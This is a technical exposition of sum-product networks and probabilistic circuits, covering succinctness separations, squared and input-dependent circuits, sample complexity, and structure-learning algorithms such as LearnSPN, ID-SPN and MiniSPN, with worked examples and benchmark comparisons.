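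*A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) compares classes of network by succinctness. Class A is at least as succinct as class B if every network in B has an equivalent in A that is at most polynomially larger. Separating the two classes requires finding distributions with small networks in A and proving that every equivalent network in B is more than polynomially larger. Except where noted, the separations below need no unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, unlike most hardness results for inference.

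### Deep and shallow networks

Martens and Medabalimi use a function called EQUAL, which is 1 if the two halves of the input are identical and 0 otherwise. A small network can compute it by pairing each variable with its counterpart in the other half. Each pair gets a sum node over two products, "both are 1" and "both are 0", and the root multiplies these sums. For 40 variables this takes 141 nodes.

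A shallow network, with one sum node over products of leaves, needs at least 2^20 products (about a million) to represent EQUAL on the same 40 variables. The function can be written as a table with a row for each setting of the first half of the variables and a column for each setting of the second. Each product node contributes a function of the row times a function of the column, which is a matrix of rank one, and a sum of k such matrices has rank at most k. The table for EQUAL has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 2^20.

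Delalleau and Bengio proved the first separation of this kind in 2011 and asked whether it still holds when the shallow network only has to approximate the function. Martens and Medabalimi showed that it does. The shallow network needs at least 2^(n/2−2)/3 products, or about 87,000 for 40 variables, even if it may put up to a quarter of its probability on unequal inputs and the probabilities of the equal inputs may differ by a factor of two.

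More layers continue to help. For every fixed d, some functions have networks of size O(n²) with d + 1 layers of products, but need more than polynomial size with d layers. The benefit of extra depth is limited if depth may grow with n, because any network of size s has an equivalent of size O(s³) and depth O(log n · log s). This result is more useful for describing growth rates than for building networks, since a network of 10,000 nodes could become one with about 10^12.

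The size of network a distribution needs depends on whether nodes can share results, as well as on depth. In a tree-structured network each node has only one parent, so a result that several parents need must be computed several times. Martens and Medabalimi give functions that fit into a general network of size O(n^(4/3)) but need a tree of size n^Ω(log n), which is more than polynomial. *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) shows that every polynomial-size network has an equivalent tree of size n^O(log n), which is still far below exponential.

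### Easy marginals without a small network

Poon and Domingos had speculated that SPNs might efficiently represent every distribution with tractable marginals. Martens and Medabalimi disproved this with a distribution over spanning trees. A spanning tree of m points is a set of m − 1 lines that connects all the points without forming a loop. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 possible lines becomes a yes-or-no variable, and the distribution gives every spanning tree the same probability. Computing a marginal then means counting the trees that include certain lines and exclude certain others, which can be done quickly with a determinant. But any smooth, decomposable SPN for this distribution, whatever its depth, has more than 2^(m/30240) nodes once m exceeds 20. The bound also applies to networks that approximate the distribution arbitrarily closely without matching it exactly.

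The proof first rewrites an SPN of size s as a sum of at most s² terms. Each term is a product g·h of two non-negative functions that share no variables, and each function depends on between a third and two thirds of all the variables. Because the terms are non-negative, they cannot cancel, so every term must be zero on any graph that is not a spanning tree.

Suppose a triangle has two of its lines among g's variables and the third among h's. If g were positive for some input with both of its lines, and h for some input with the third, combining the two inputs would give positive probability to a graph with a loop. So for each such triangle, the term must give zero probability either to every graph with the pair or to every graph with the single line. Each term has at least m³/60 such triangles, and only an exponentially small share of spanning trees avoids all the pairs and single lines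 it must exclude. Covering all the trees therefore takes exponentially many terms.

The exponent is divided by a very large constant, so the bound reaches a million nodes only at about 600,000 points, and for a thousand points it is too small to be useful. Martens and Medabalimi expected a tighter analysis to improve it substantially. They also left open whether the distributions people want to model in practice resemble this one.

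### The cost of a single fixed tree

Some of the harder queries need a structured-decomposable network, which is built on a single vtree. Such a network can be exponentially larger than one that is only decomposable. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) credits Pipatsrisawat and Capelli with independently proving, in their doctoral theses, that some logical functions have small decomposable circuits but only exponentially large structured ones.

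The result also applies to SPNs, by a translation that de Colnet and Mengel use for related classes. Replacing every sum with "or", every product with "and" and every positive constant with "true" turns an SPN into a logical circuit with the same graph, which is true exactly on the inputs with non-zero probability. So a small structured SPN that is positive exactly on the solutions of one of these functions would give a small structured logical circuit for that function, and no such circuit exists.

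The rank argument for EQUAL helps to explain what a vtree restricts. Divide the variables into two groups, A and B. The separation rank of a function f across this cut is the smallest R for which

f(x_A, x_B) = Σ_{r=1..R} g_r(x_A) · h_r(x_B).

A rank of 1 means that f is a product of one function for each group, and a high rank means that the groups interact in many independent ways. EQUAL has separation rank 2^(n/2) between its two halves, but rank 1 if each variable is in the same group as the one it must equal.

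*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses separation rank to compare structured circuits with Transformers, the networks behind large language models. If a cut separates the variables below one vtree node from all the others, the circuit's separation rank is at most the number of independent functions that the part below that node passes upward, so a network with 100 nodes at that point has a rank of at most 100. A cut that runs through many vtree nodes can have a much higher rank, up to the product of their widths. A circuit therefore needs fewer nodes to represent strong dependencies between variables close together in the vtree than between distant ones.

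Zhao and colleagues state that every structured circuit has some cut on which its separation rank is comparable to a Transformer's. But their proof gives only an upper bound on the circuit's rank, and similar upper bounds do not imply similar capacity. The network for EQUAL shows that a structured circuit can reach such ranks. It is structured-decomposable, with partners as neighbours in the vtree, and has rank 2^(n/2) even though its sum nodes have only two children.

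### Copying tasks and fixed routing

To test the effect of the vtree, Zhao and colleagues generated two kinds of random sequence. In the "adjacent" data, each symbol appears twice in a row, and in the "distant" data, the second half of the sequence repeats the first. The distant task is EQUAL with a larger alphabet. They trained one circuit whose vtree paired neighbouring positions and another whose vtree paired each position in the first half with its copy in the second. The table gives the average loss per symbol (the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better).

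| Data | Circuit pairing neighbours | Circuit pairing distant copies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

These losses are consistent with an alphabet of 512 symbols and sequences of 32 symbols. If those were the settings, uniform guessing would give a loss of ln 512, or 6.24. A model that copied perfectly would still have to guess 15 of the 31 predicted symbols, for a loss of 3.02. The circuit with the right vtree would then be within 5% of the optimum, while the one with the wrong vtree would be no better than uniform guessing.

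A Transformer does not have this problem because the positions its attention mechanism combines depend on the input. Zhao and colleagues tried to show that fixed routing also hurts Transformers, by restricting attention to a fixed tree and training on a mixture of both tasks. The evidence for this is weaker. The unrestricted model had a loss of 3.077, against 3.154 and 3.312 for the two restricted ones, but the 3.312 has a reported spread of ±0.461. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the better restricted model was only 0.009 behind the unrestricted one.

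A circuit can use two vtrees by joining a network built on each with a sum node at the root. The result is decomposable but no longer structured, so it keeps exact marginals but loses the guarantees for products of networks. Zhao and colleagues prove that this can reduce the size by more than a polynomial factor, assuming there are two functions with no good vtree in common. The older separation for logical circuits supports the same conclusion without that assumption.

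In practice, the gains varied by dataset. On the mixed copying data, joining two trained circuits reduced the loss from 6.219 to 5.431, while training the same joint structure from scratch reached 6.117. On UD-ATIS, a set of sentences about air travel, joining reduced the loss from 6.975 to 6.779, and training from scratch did slightly better, at 6.755. On Penn Treebank, the loss stayed at 6.527.

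Even the best result on the copying data is far from what the structure allows. A sum node with equal weights gives each sequence at least half the probability that its better child gives it. This adds at most ln 2 to the loss of the whole sequence, or about 0.02 per symbol. Joining two circuits as good as those in the table should therefore give a loss of about 3.2. The gap must come from how these components were sized or trained, which is consistent with the authors' view that optimizing such networks is an open problem.

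### Mixing probabilities and mixing scores

Zhao and colleagues found another disadvantage in how circuits predict the next word. Given the preceding words, a circuit computes a probability for each of k latent states, and each state has a fixed distribution over the vocabulary. The prediction is the weighted average of these k distributions. It can give a word more than half of the probability only if at least one state's distribution does, and each distribution can do so for at most one word. A model with 128 states can therefore be more than 50% confident in at most 128 different words across all contexts.

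A Transformer instead computes a score, or logit, for each word, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. This lets a few dimensions single out many words. Suppose each word has its own vector on a circle, and its score is the inner product with a vector for the context. If the context vector points at one word, that word has the highest score, and lengthening the context vector brings the word's probability closer to 1. Two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary in principle, although the context vectors may have to be very long.

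To separate this effect from the handling of context, the experiment used four models:

- a hidden Markov model (HMM), a simple kind of circuit that averages probabilities;
- a Logit-HMM, which feeds the logarithms of the HMM's state probabilities into a layer that outputs scores;
- an ordinary Transformer with two layers;
- a Prob-Transformer, with the same two layers but an output that averages probabilities.

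The smallest task was to predict the last character of an English word, with a vocabulary of 54 characters and 4 to 10 latent dimensions. The other two tasks were next-token prediction on Penn Treebank, with 17,736 training sequences of 64 tokens, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 200,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Both used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 8 to 128 latent dimensions.

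Models that output scores beat their probability-averaging counterparts on all three datasets. On Penn Treebank, the Logit-HMM performed about as well as the Transformer. On WikiText, it beat the HMM and even the Prob-Transformer, but the Transformer did better, which suggests that context matters more on larger datasets.

The comparison between the two Transformers is cleaner than the one between the two HMMs because both Transformers have 13.27 million parameters at 128 dimensions. The Logit-HMM has 12.93 million and the HMM only 6.45 million, so some of the Logit-HMM's advantage may come from its size. Experiments with models this small can show that the output layer matters when there are far fewer dimensions than words, but not how much of the gap it would explain in language models of current scale or in circuits with many thousands of states.

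The Logit-HMM also loses the main advantage of a circuit. Its predictions no longer come from a sum-product network, so arbitrary marginals are again hard to compute, as in other autoregressive models.

### Subtracting and squaring

The spanning-tree proof depends on non-negative terms not cancelling. Negative weights allow terms to cancel, and Valiant showed in 1980 that subtraction can make an unrestricted arithmetic circuit exponentially smaller. De Colnet and Mengel proved that subtraction does not make deterministic circuits smaller. In a deterministic circuit, only one term is non-zero for any input, so any minus signs in that term must cancel for the output to be non-negative, and deleting them all leaves the output unchanged.

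With negative weights, a network might output a negative "probability". Loconte and colleagues proposed in 2024 to square the output c(x) of the whole circuit, which gives

p(x) = c(x)² / Σ_x c(x)².

Computing the denominator requires multiplying the circuit by itself, which is tractable for structured-decomposable circuits but can square their size. *3D Student Splatting and Scooping* (2025), a paper on rendering three-dimensional scenes, reports that squaring a mixture made every pair of components interact and slowed evaluation significantly. The final method therefore kept the negative components but dropped the square.

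Loconte and colleagues proved that squared circuits can be exponentially smaller than structured circuits with non-negative weights. In *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) proved that structured circuits with non-negative weights can also be exponentially smaller than squared circuits. Their example gives each input a probability proportional to one plus the number its digits form in binary. A structured circuit with non-negative weights can represent this function by adding one term per digit. A squared circuit has to represent a square root of the function, and the table of that root's values has exponentially high rank because it contains the square roots of many different primes.

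Their solution, the Inception PC, adds up the squares of several sums. It includes both older types as special cases and allows complex weights. Inference is still exact, in a network of at most quadratic size. Wang and Van den Broeck report a better fit than either older type on various tabular and image datasets, even at equal computation time. But an Inception PC has to be structured-decomposable, so it is still tied to one vtree. *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) constructs circuits with negative weights that are decomposable but not structured-decomposable.

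### Weights that depend on the input

An ordinary sum node uses the same weights for every input. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) instead gives each child a learned centre, and the node uses the child whose centre is nearest to the input. The region closest to each centre is called a Voronoi cell.

This breaks exact inference even with one sum node and fully independent leaves. With centres at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the boundary between the cells is the line x1 = x2. One cell then contains all points where x2 is greater than x1, so the range of integration for x2 depends on x1 and the integral no longer splits into one factor per variable. Evidence that ties variables together causes the same difficulty.

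One remedy is to bound the marginals instead of computing them exactly. Sidheekh and Natarajan place one box inside each cell and another around it. Integrals over boxes split by variable, so the boxes give guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every marginal. Cutting the boxes into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables.

The other remedy restricts the cells by dividing the variables into blocks that match the circuit's product nodes. Each block has its own Voronoi cells, and a joint cell combines one cell from each block. Inference is exact again, and with two blocks per node and K cells per block it takes time proportional to the network's size times K². But such cells cannot follow a slanted boundary that involves variables from different blocks.

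The table shows the average log-likelihood on test data (higher is better) for circuits built on a tree of latent variables.

| Dataset (variables) | Constant weights, exact | Restricted cells, exact | Unrestricted cells, guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| power (6) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5.10 to 6.77 |
| gas (8) | 7.22 | 7.07 | 10.57 to 13.17 |
| hepmass (21) | −20.36 | −20.35 | −19.10 to −1.61 |
| miniboone (43) | −25.43 | −25.36 | −26.46 to −8.95 |

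The restricted cells preserve exact inference but barely change the fit. The unrestricted cells clearly improve the fit on the two smallest datasets, where even the lower limit is well above the exact scores. With 43 variables, the upper and lower limits differ by 17.5 on the log scale, a factor of about 40 million in probability. These limits were calculated without cutting the boxes further, but a range this wide would be useless for most decisions.

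### How much data a network needs

A distribution may fit into a small network and still take too much data to learn. Aden-Ali and Ashtiani (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Sum-Product Networks*, bounded the number of samples for tree-structured SPNs with a known structure. Their measure of error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a network with k weights and e leaves, each over a variable with d values, an error of at most ε requires about

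(e·d + k) / ε²

samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the leaves are d-dimensional Gaussians, d² replaces d. The bound is therefore almost linear in the number of parameters, and depth does not add to it. For Gaussian leaves it is also close to the best possible in general, because ordinary Gaussian mixtures already need about that many samples.

The clinic's network has two weights and six leaves with two values each, so for ε = 0.01 the formula gives 14/0.0001, or 140,000 patients. With that many patients, the estimated probability of every event would be within one percentage point of the true value. This is little help with rare events, because if the true probability is 0.1%, the estimate could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.1%.

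The proof does not supply a practical learning algorithm. In the proof, an encoder that knows the true distribution describes it to a decoder in a short message made up of a few of the samples and some extra bits. A learner without the encoder can try every message, decode each one into a candidate network and use the data to choose among them. With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, the weights alone take more than 1,000 bits, so there are more than 2^1000 candidates.

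The bound also assumes that the data come from an SPN with the given structure. Aden-Ali and Ashtiani left open what happens when this assumption fails, and how many samples are necessary for networks in which nodes share children. In most applications nobody knows a suitable structure beforehand, so an algorithm has to find one from the same data.

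## Learning a structure by recursive splitting

The best-known algorithm for learning an SPN's structure is LearnSPN, which Gens and Domingos introduced in *Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks* (2013). It treats the data as a table with one row per case and one column per variable, and repeatedly cuts the table into smaller blocks. A cut between columns becomes a product node, and a cut between rows becomes a sum node. The weights come from the number of rows in each block, so the algorithm learns the structure and the parameters together.

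### How LearnSPN works

Given a block with rows T and variables V, LearnSPN follows these steps:

1. If V contains one variable, return a leaf fitted to that variable's values in T.
2. Otherwise, test every pair of variables for dependence, and draw a line between each pair that appears dependent.
3. If the lines leave two or more unconnected groups of variables, return a product node with one child per group, and run the algorithm on each group.
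4. If all the variables are connected, cluster the rows by similarity. Return a sum node with one child per cluster, weighted by the cluster's share of the rows, and run the algorithm on each cluster.

The resulting network is always smooth, because splitting the rows gives every child the same variables, and always decomposable, because splitting the columns gives the children disjoint sets of variables. It is also always a tree.

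For the dependence test, Gens and Domingos used the G-test:

G(X1, X2) = 2 · Σ c(x1, x2) · ln( c(x1, x2) · |T| / (c(x1) · c(x2)) )

Here c counts the rows with the given values, |T| is the number of rows in the block, and the sum runs over all combinations of values. If the two variables are independent, each combination should occur about c(x1) · c(x2)/|T| times, so the logarithms are close to zero. G is twice the log-likelihood that a model would lose on these rows by treating the variables as independent. Gens and Domingos tried significance levels of 0.0015 and 0.0001 and kept whichever did better on validation data. For two yes-or-no variables, these levels require G to exceed about 10.1 and 15.1.

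The clustering step fits a mixture in which all the variables are independent within each cluster:

P(V) = Σ_i P(C_i) · Π_j P(X_j | C_i)

The algorithm therefore looks for groups of rows within which the variables no longer depend on each other. It finds these clusters with "hard" expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between assigning each row to its most probable cluster and re-estimating the clusters. A penalty limits the number of clusters by requiring each extra one to raise the log-likelihood by more than λ times the number of variables, where λ is set between 0.2 and 0.8.

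In the original description, the recursion stops only at single variables. In *Simplifying, Regularizing and Strengthening Sum-Product Network Structure Learning* (2015), Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito also stop it when a block has fewer than m rows, and then treat the block's variables as independent. They tried values of m from 10 to 500.

Each leaf also needs smoothing. If a value never occurs in a block, its raw frequency is zero, and a single test row with that value can have probability zero under the whole network. The average log-likelihood would then be minus infinity. Laplace smoothing adds a small constant α to every count:

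P(X = x) = (c(x) + α) / (|T| + α · k)

where k is the number of values X can take. Gens and Domingos set α to 0.1.

### Eight rows by hand

Suppose the data have three yes-or-no variables and eight rows:

| Number of rows | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B always agree, so only two of their combinations occur, four times each. Since 4 · 8/(4 · 4) = 2, G = 2 · (4 ln 2 + 4 ln 2), or about 11.1. Each combination of A and C occurs twice. Since 2 · 8/(4 · 4) = 1 and ln 1 = 0, G is 0 for A and C. The same is true for B and C.

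With the threshold at 10.1, the only line joins A and B. The root becomes a product node with a leaf for C, which has probability 0.5, and a child for A and B together. The algorithm cannot separate A from B in that child, so it clusters the rows. Using two clusters, one with A = B = 1 and one with A = B = 0, raises the unsmoothed log-likelihood by 8 ln 2, or about 5.5. The penalty for the extra cluster is at most 0.8 · 2 = 1.6, so the algorithm keeps both. The sum node gives each a weight of 4/8. Both variables are constant within each cluster, so G is 0 and the algorithm splits A and B into separate leaves.

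Without smoothing, the network gives P(A=1, B=1) = 0.5 · 1 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 · 0 = 0.5, which matches the data. With add-one smoothing (α = 1), the probability that A = 1 becomes (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 5/6 in one cluster and 1/6 in the other, and the same holds for B. Then

P(A=1, B=1) = 0.5 · (5/6)² + 0.5 · (1/6)² = 13/36,

or about 0.36. The two combinations in which A and B disagree never occur in the data, but together they now have a probability of 10/36, or 28%. With α = 0.1 they would have only 4.6%. Smoothing has the most effect in small blocks, and recursive splitting produces many of them.

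The stricter threshold of 15.1 gives a different network. With eight rows, G for two yes-or-no variables cannot exceed 11.1, however strongly they depend on each other, so the algorithm would treat A and B as independent and give P(A=1, B=1) = 0.25. Passing the threshold requires at least eleven rows. A split into a product node therefore means only that the test found too little evidence of dependence. This is a particular concern with rare failures.

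Vergari and colleagues describe a safeguard in which LearnSPN, at the top of the network, always clusters the rows before testing the variables. In this example, clustering first would reveal the link between A and B even with the stricter threshold. The root would be a sum node over two products of three leaves each, with two identical leaves for C where one would be enough.

### What a greedy search can miss

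LearnSPN never revises a split. Gens and Domingos proved that, under certain conditions, the result is still a local optimum, meaning that no local regrouping of rows or variables would give a higher likelihood on the training data. The proof takes the number of clusters at each step as given. It also assumes that the clustering can divide a row between clusters, and that a perfect test detects every dependence, including those that involve more than two variables. The practical algorithm assigns each row to a single cluster and tests only pairs of variables.

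Testing variables in pairs can miss a dependence completely. Suppose A and B are fair coins and C is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of these variables are independent, but together they determine the third. If LearnSPN tests this block before clustering it, it separates all three variables and gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8, although four of them are impossible. An algorithm exists that finds the best division of the variables into two groups, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, and Gens and Domingos found it too slow.

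Even the pairwise tests take a lot of computing time. The standard benchmark goes up to 1,556 variables, which gives about 1.2 million pairs in the first block alone. In *Cutset Networks* (2014), Rahman, Kothalkar and Gogate identified these tests as the main reason learning tractable models was slow. They wrote that several methods, including LearnSPN, needed more than ten hours for 200 variables and 10,000 rows.

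Ghandi, Quost and de Campos (2024) showed in *Soft Learning Probabilistic Circuits* that, under mild assumptions, LearnSPN greedily maximizes likelihood. Each further split can only raise the likelihood of the training data compared with stopping there, so users can't use that likelihood to decide when to stop. They have to control overfitting through the thresholds, the penalty and the minimum block size. Unlike later search methods, LearnSPN also has no score for the whole network.

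Ghandi and colleagues were mainly concerned with hard clustering, which uses each row to train only one child of a sum node, even though every child can contribute to the answer during inference. This distorts the fit where clusters overlap. For example, an equal mixture of two bell curves might have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. If hard clustering splits the data at zero, the two groups have means of about −1.17 and 1.17 and standard deviations of about 0.80. Bell curves fitted to these groups are too far apart and too narrow, and at the value 4 their mixture gives only about a fifth of the true density.

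Their method, SoftLearn, divides each row among the children instead. Every row starts with a weight of 1, and each clustering step splits that weight according to how well the row fits each cluster. One of their two clustering methods uses the row's distance d_i from the centre of each cluster i:

v_i ∝ exp( β · (1 − d_i / Σ_j d_j) )

The shares v_i are rescaled to sum to 1. If a row is at distance 1 from one centre and 3 from another, β = 2 gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27, while β = 10 gives 0.993 and 0.007, which is almost a hard assignment. The dependence tests and the leaves then use sums of weights instead of counts.

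SoftLearn achieved a higher likelihood than LearnSPN in most of the reported comparisons, but soft clustering can require much more computation. With hard clustering, the blocks at each level contain no more rows in total than the original data. With soft clustering, every row with a non-zero weight goes to every child, so ten successive two-way splits can produce 1,024 blocks that each contain the whole dataset. Gens and Domingos had considered soft clustering for LearnSPN but chose hard clustering because it was considerably more efficient.

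### Direct interactions between variables

Some dependencies are difficult to express through clusters. Rooshenas and Lowd (2014), in *Learning Sum-Product Networks with Direct and Indirect Variable Interactions*, give the example of a 6-by-6 grid of yes-or-no variables, where each variable directly influences only its neighbours. Such a model is called a Markov network, and this one is small enough for exact inference.

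An SPN can represent the grid by using a column of six variables to separate the left side from the right. Once the six values are fixed, the two sides are independent. There are 2^6 = 64 ways to fix them, so the SPN has a sum node with 64 children, one for each setting. Below each child, a product node separates the two sides.

To learn this structure from data, LearnSPN would have to find exactly those 64 clusters among all possible groupings of the rows. Clustering by similarity works poorly here, because two rows that differ in one variable of the separating column belong in different clusters even if they agree on the other 35 variables. The next level is harder because it consists of 64 separate clustering problems, each with 1/64 of the data. With 16,000 rows, each cluster would have about 250 rows, and another 64-way split would leave about four in each. A method that looks directly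 for links between variables can learn the grid easily.

If the variables are independent within each of several hidden clusters, an SPN needs only one sum node, while a Markov network over the same variables, without a variable for the cluster, would need exponentially many parameters.

Rooshenas and Lowd therefore combined the two approaches in ID-SPN, where "ID" stands for "indirect" and "direct". Its upper levels consist of sum and product nodes, as in LearnSPN, and its leaves are arithmetic circuits that represent Markov networks over several variables. An existing algorithm called ACMN learns each leaf by adding links between variables, with a penalty for circuit size. These circuits are smooth and decomposable, so the whole model still gives exact marginals.

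In its basic form, ID-SPN starts with one circuit for all the data. At each step it takes the leaf with the most rows and tries to replace it with a small subtree. To build the subtree, it splits the variables if it can, clusters the rows, and learns a new circuit for each block. It keeps the replacement only if it raises the likelihood of the training data. In the experiments, Rooshenas and Lowd started with a mixture of circuits to save time, because the algorithm had always split the single starting circuit in early tests. They also stopped after 5, 10 or 15 steps to limit overfitting.

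Vergari and colleagues used a simpler kind of leaf called a Chow–Liu tree, a Bayesian network in which each variable has at most one parent. The learning algorithm measures the dependence between every pair of variables and keeps the strongest links that form a tree. Such a leaf could represent A and B in the eight-row example without clustering, as P(A) · P(B | A). With add-one smoothing of each probability table, P(A=1, B=1) would be 0.5 · 5/6, or about 0.42, closer to the observed 0.5 than the clustered network's 0.36.

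### Smaller trees and shared parts

LearnSPN often produces wide, shallow networks because its clustering step can create many children at once. Vergari and colleagues allowed only two clusters per step, so the algorithm tests the variables again before it divides the rows further. They evaluated this change on 19 datasets, with and without Chow–Liu leaves. The table gives the number of edges for four of these datasets, including edges inside the Chow–Liu leaves.

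| Dataset | LearnSPN | Two-way splits | Two-way splits and Chow–Liu leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 7,509 | 1,133 | 1,133 |
| Audio | 70,036 | 16,421 | 4,059 |
| Accidents | 48,654 | 12,367 | 10,547 |
| Netflix | 17,742 | 25,009 | 4,132 |

The network for the Audio data has 4,059 edges instead of 70,036, so it should answer marginal queries about 17 times as fast. The smaller networks usually fitted the data about as well as the larger ones. Two-way splits alone gave a significantly better test likelihood than LearnSPN on six datasets and a significantly worse one on two.

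To improve the fit further, they used bagging. They drew 50 random samples of the training rows with replacement, learned a network from each, and joined the networks under a sum node with equal weights. The result is still an SPN, and unlucky splits in any one network influence it less, but it requires storing and evaluating 50 networks instead of one.

All these networks are trees, so they share no parts, except inside ID-SPN's circuits. The eight-row example therefore stores two identical leaves for C where one would do. In a larger network, the duplicates may be whole subtrees, learned separately because an earlier clustering step put their rows in different blocks. Martens and Medabalimi showed that for some distributions the extra size is more than polynomial.

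One repair is to merge similar subtrees after learning. If two nodes describe the same variables and have nearly the same distribution, a single node can replace both. This preserves smoothness and decomposability because no node's scope changes. It can improve the estimates, since the merged node can be estimated from the rows in both blocks. In the example, the merged leaf for C would use all eight rows instead of four. But if the two distributions differ, merging removes a real difference between the clusters. Bagged ensembles of merged networks later achieved the best test likelihood on 8 of the 20 benchmark datasets, with two ties, in a comparison that included ID-SPN.

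Another option is to search for a graph from the start. In *Greedy Structure Search for Sum-Product Networks* (2015), Dennis and Ventura used a greedy search that reuses parts of earlier methods but can produce networks in which nodes share children. These less restricted structures also did better in their experiments. Their 2012 structure learner, the first for SPNs, already allowed sharing, but it grouped variables with similar values, so it could separate a variable from its exact opposite even though each determines the other.

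### Missing values and mixed data

The original LearnSPN assumes that every variable is discrete and no values are missing. In *A Minimalistic Approach to Sum-Product Network Learning for Real Applications*, Krakovna and Looks (2016) wanted to model people in Google's Knowledge Graph, the database of facts behind the information panels in Google Search. One of their datasets had 83 yes-or-no variables, mostly about professions, and 4 continuous ones. Another had 14 continuous variables for the dates of events in the lives of people and their spouses, with about 95% of the values missing.

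The MiniSPN algorithm tests each pair of variables using only the rows that contain both values, and it treats the pair as independent if there are too few such rows. This happens easily when data are sparse. If 95% of each variable's values were missing at random, only about 25 of 10,000 rows would contain both values for a given pair. The network would then often show two variables as independent because too few rows recorded both.

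For the test, MiniSPN also makes each continuous variable binary by splitting it at its median within the current block. This avoids discretizing the data before learning, but it can miss some relationships. Suppose X is symmetric around zero and Y is its square. Y is above its median equally often whether X is positive or negative, so the test detects no dependence even though X determines Y.

MiniSPN tries only two clusters at a time and keeps them if they improve the likelihood on validation data. It therefore doesn't need LearnSPN's cluster penalty, repeated restarts or search over settings. On a collection of newsgroup posts, MiniSPN took 139 seconds, compared with about eight hours for LearnSPN. Krakovna and Looks describe the two methods as similar in fit across the 20 benchmark datasets, and MiniSPN had the higher test likelihood on 12 of them. But MiniSPN did far worse on Ad, a dataset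 of internet advertisements, evidently because it missed strong dependencies. Its average log-likelihood there was −49.2, against −22 for LearnSPN.

Mixed data also require different leaves. In SoftLearn, the leaf for a discrete variable holds a table of probabilities and the leaf for a continuous variable holds a bell curve. The sum nodes above can combine several bell curves into more complicated shapes, but Ghandi and colleagues note that this works only if the algorithm splits the data suitably and has enough rows. They built SoftLearn on an implementation that used separate dependence tests for different types of variable. They replaced these with a single test on discretized values, partly because the results of different tests are hard to compare on one scale.

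### The 20-dataset benchmark

Most of these methods have been compared on the 20 datasets that Gens and Domingos used for LearnSPN. The datasets have 16 to 1,556 binary variables and 1,600 to 291,326 training rows, and cover subjects such as website clicks, plant habitats, DNA sequences and film ratings. The usual measure is the average log-likelihood per test row.

The main comparison outside the SPN family is with WinMine, a toolkit that learns Bayesian networks without requiring tractable inference. On most of the datasets, LearnSPN's likelihood did not differ significantly from WinMine's. LearnSPN took between 4 minutes and 12 hours to learn a network, while WinMine took between 1 second and 10 minutes.

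Rooshenas and Lowd found that ID-SPN had a higher average log-likelihood than LearnSPN on all 20 datasets, and that the difference was statistically significant on 11. Compared with WinMine, ID-SPN was significantly better on 13 and significantly worse on 4. The table shows six of the datasets, with the bagged Chow–Liu version by Vergari and colleagues in the last column.

| Dataset | Variables | LearnSPN | ID-SPN | WinMine | Bagged, with Chow–Liu leaves |
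|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 16 | −6.11 | −6.02 | −6.02 | −6.01 |
| Netflix | 100 | −57.33 | −56.36 | −57.03 | −56.37 |
| Accidents | 111 | −30.04 | −26.98 | −26.32 | −28.35 |
| DNA | 180 | −82.52 | −81.21 | −80.65 | −80.07 |
| WebKB | 839 | −158.20 | −151.84 | −157.43 | −149.85 |
| Ad | 1,556 | −19.73 | −19.00 | −18.35 | −13.60 |

On the Accidents dataset, ID-SPN's average log-likelihood is 3.06 higher than LearnSPN's, so it gives a typical test row about 21 times the probability. WinMine still does better than ID-SPN there, so requiring tractable inference led to a worse fit on that dataset. On WebKB, a collection of web pages, ID-SPN does much better than WinMine.

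The ranking depends partly on tuning. ID-SPN has so many settings that Rooshenas and Lowd sampled them at random instead of trying every combination. Vergari and colleagues could not reproduce the published ID-SPN results with the public software, so they compared their bagged networks with scores supplied by its developers. The bagged networks were significantly better on 13 of 19 datasets and significantly worse on 5.

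### Speed and accuracy of queries

A model with a good likelihood can still give poor answers if users have to approximate its probabilities. To measure this, Gens and Domingos drew 1,000 test rows from each dataset and used each model to find the probability of some of a row's values given some of the others. They computed these probabilities exactly with the SPNs and estimated them for the Bayesian networks with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each unknown variable given the rest.

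With 30% of the variables as evidence and 10% as the query, the SPNs took 24 milliseconds per query on average, and the WinMine networks took 1,621. The SPNs were usually more accurate as well. On Accidents, their average log-probability per query variable was −0.300, compared with −0.526 for WinMine. When the query covered half of the variables, the SPN scored −0.245 and WinMine −0.790. WinMine did better on some of the smaller queries, including those on Jester, a dataset of joke ratings, where it scored −0.638 and the SPN −0.722. Running WinMine's sampler 10 or 100 times as long did not close the overall gap in accuracy.

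Much of that gap comes from how the queries were scored. For the newsgroup posts, answering a query on half of the variables means estimating the probability that 455 words are all present or absent exactly as in the test row. A sampler that draws 1,000 examples will probably never produce that combination. Gens and Domingos also tried a different approximation, loopy belief propagation, and scored each query variable separately. The SPNs then did better than WinMine on 12 of the 20 datasets, a much smaller advantage.

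Rooshenas and Lowd scored WinMine's answers both jointly and one variable at a time, and used the higher score. They also gave the models all remaining variables as evidence. For queries on half of the newsgroup variables, ID-SPN scored −0.164 and WinMine −0.171. In the LearnSPN experiment, with less evidence and joint scoring, WinMine had scored −0.715. The remaining difference was small but consistent. Across 100 combinations of dataset and query size, ID-SPN was significantly more accurate in 95 and significantly less accurate in one.

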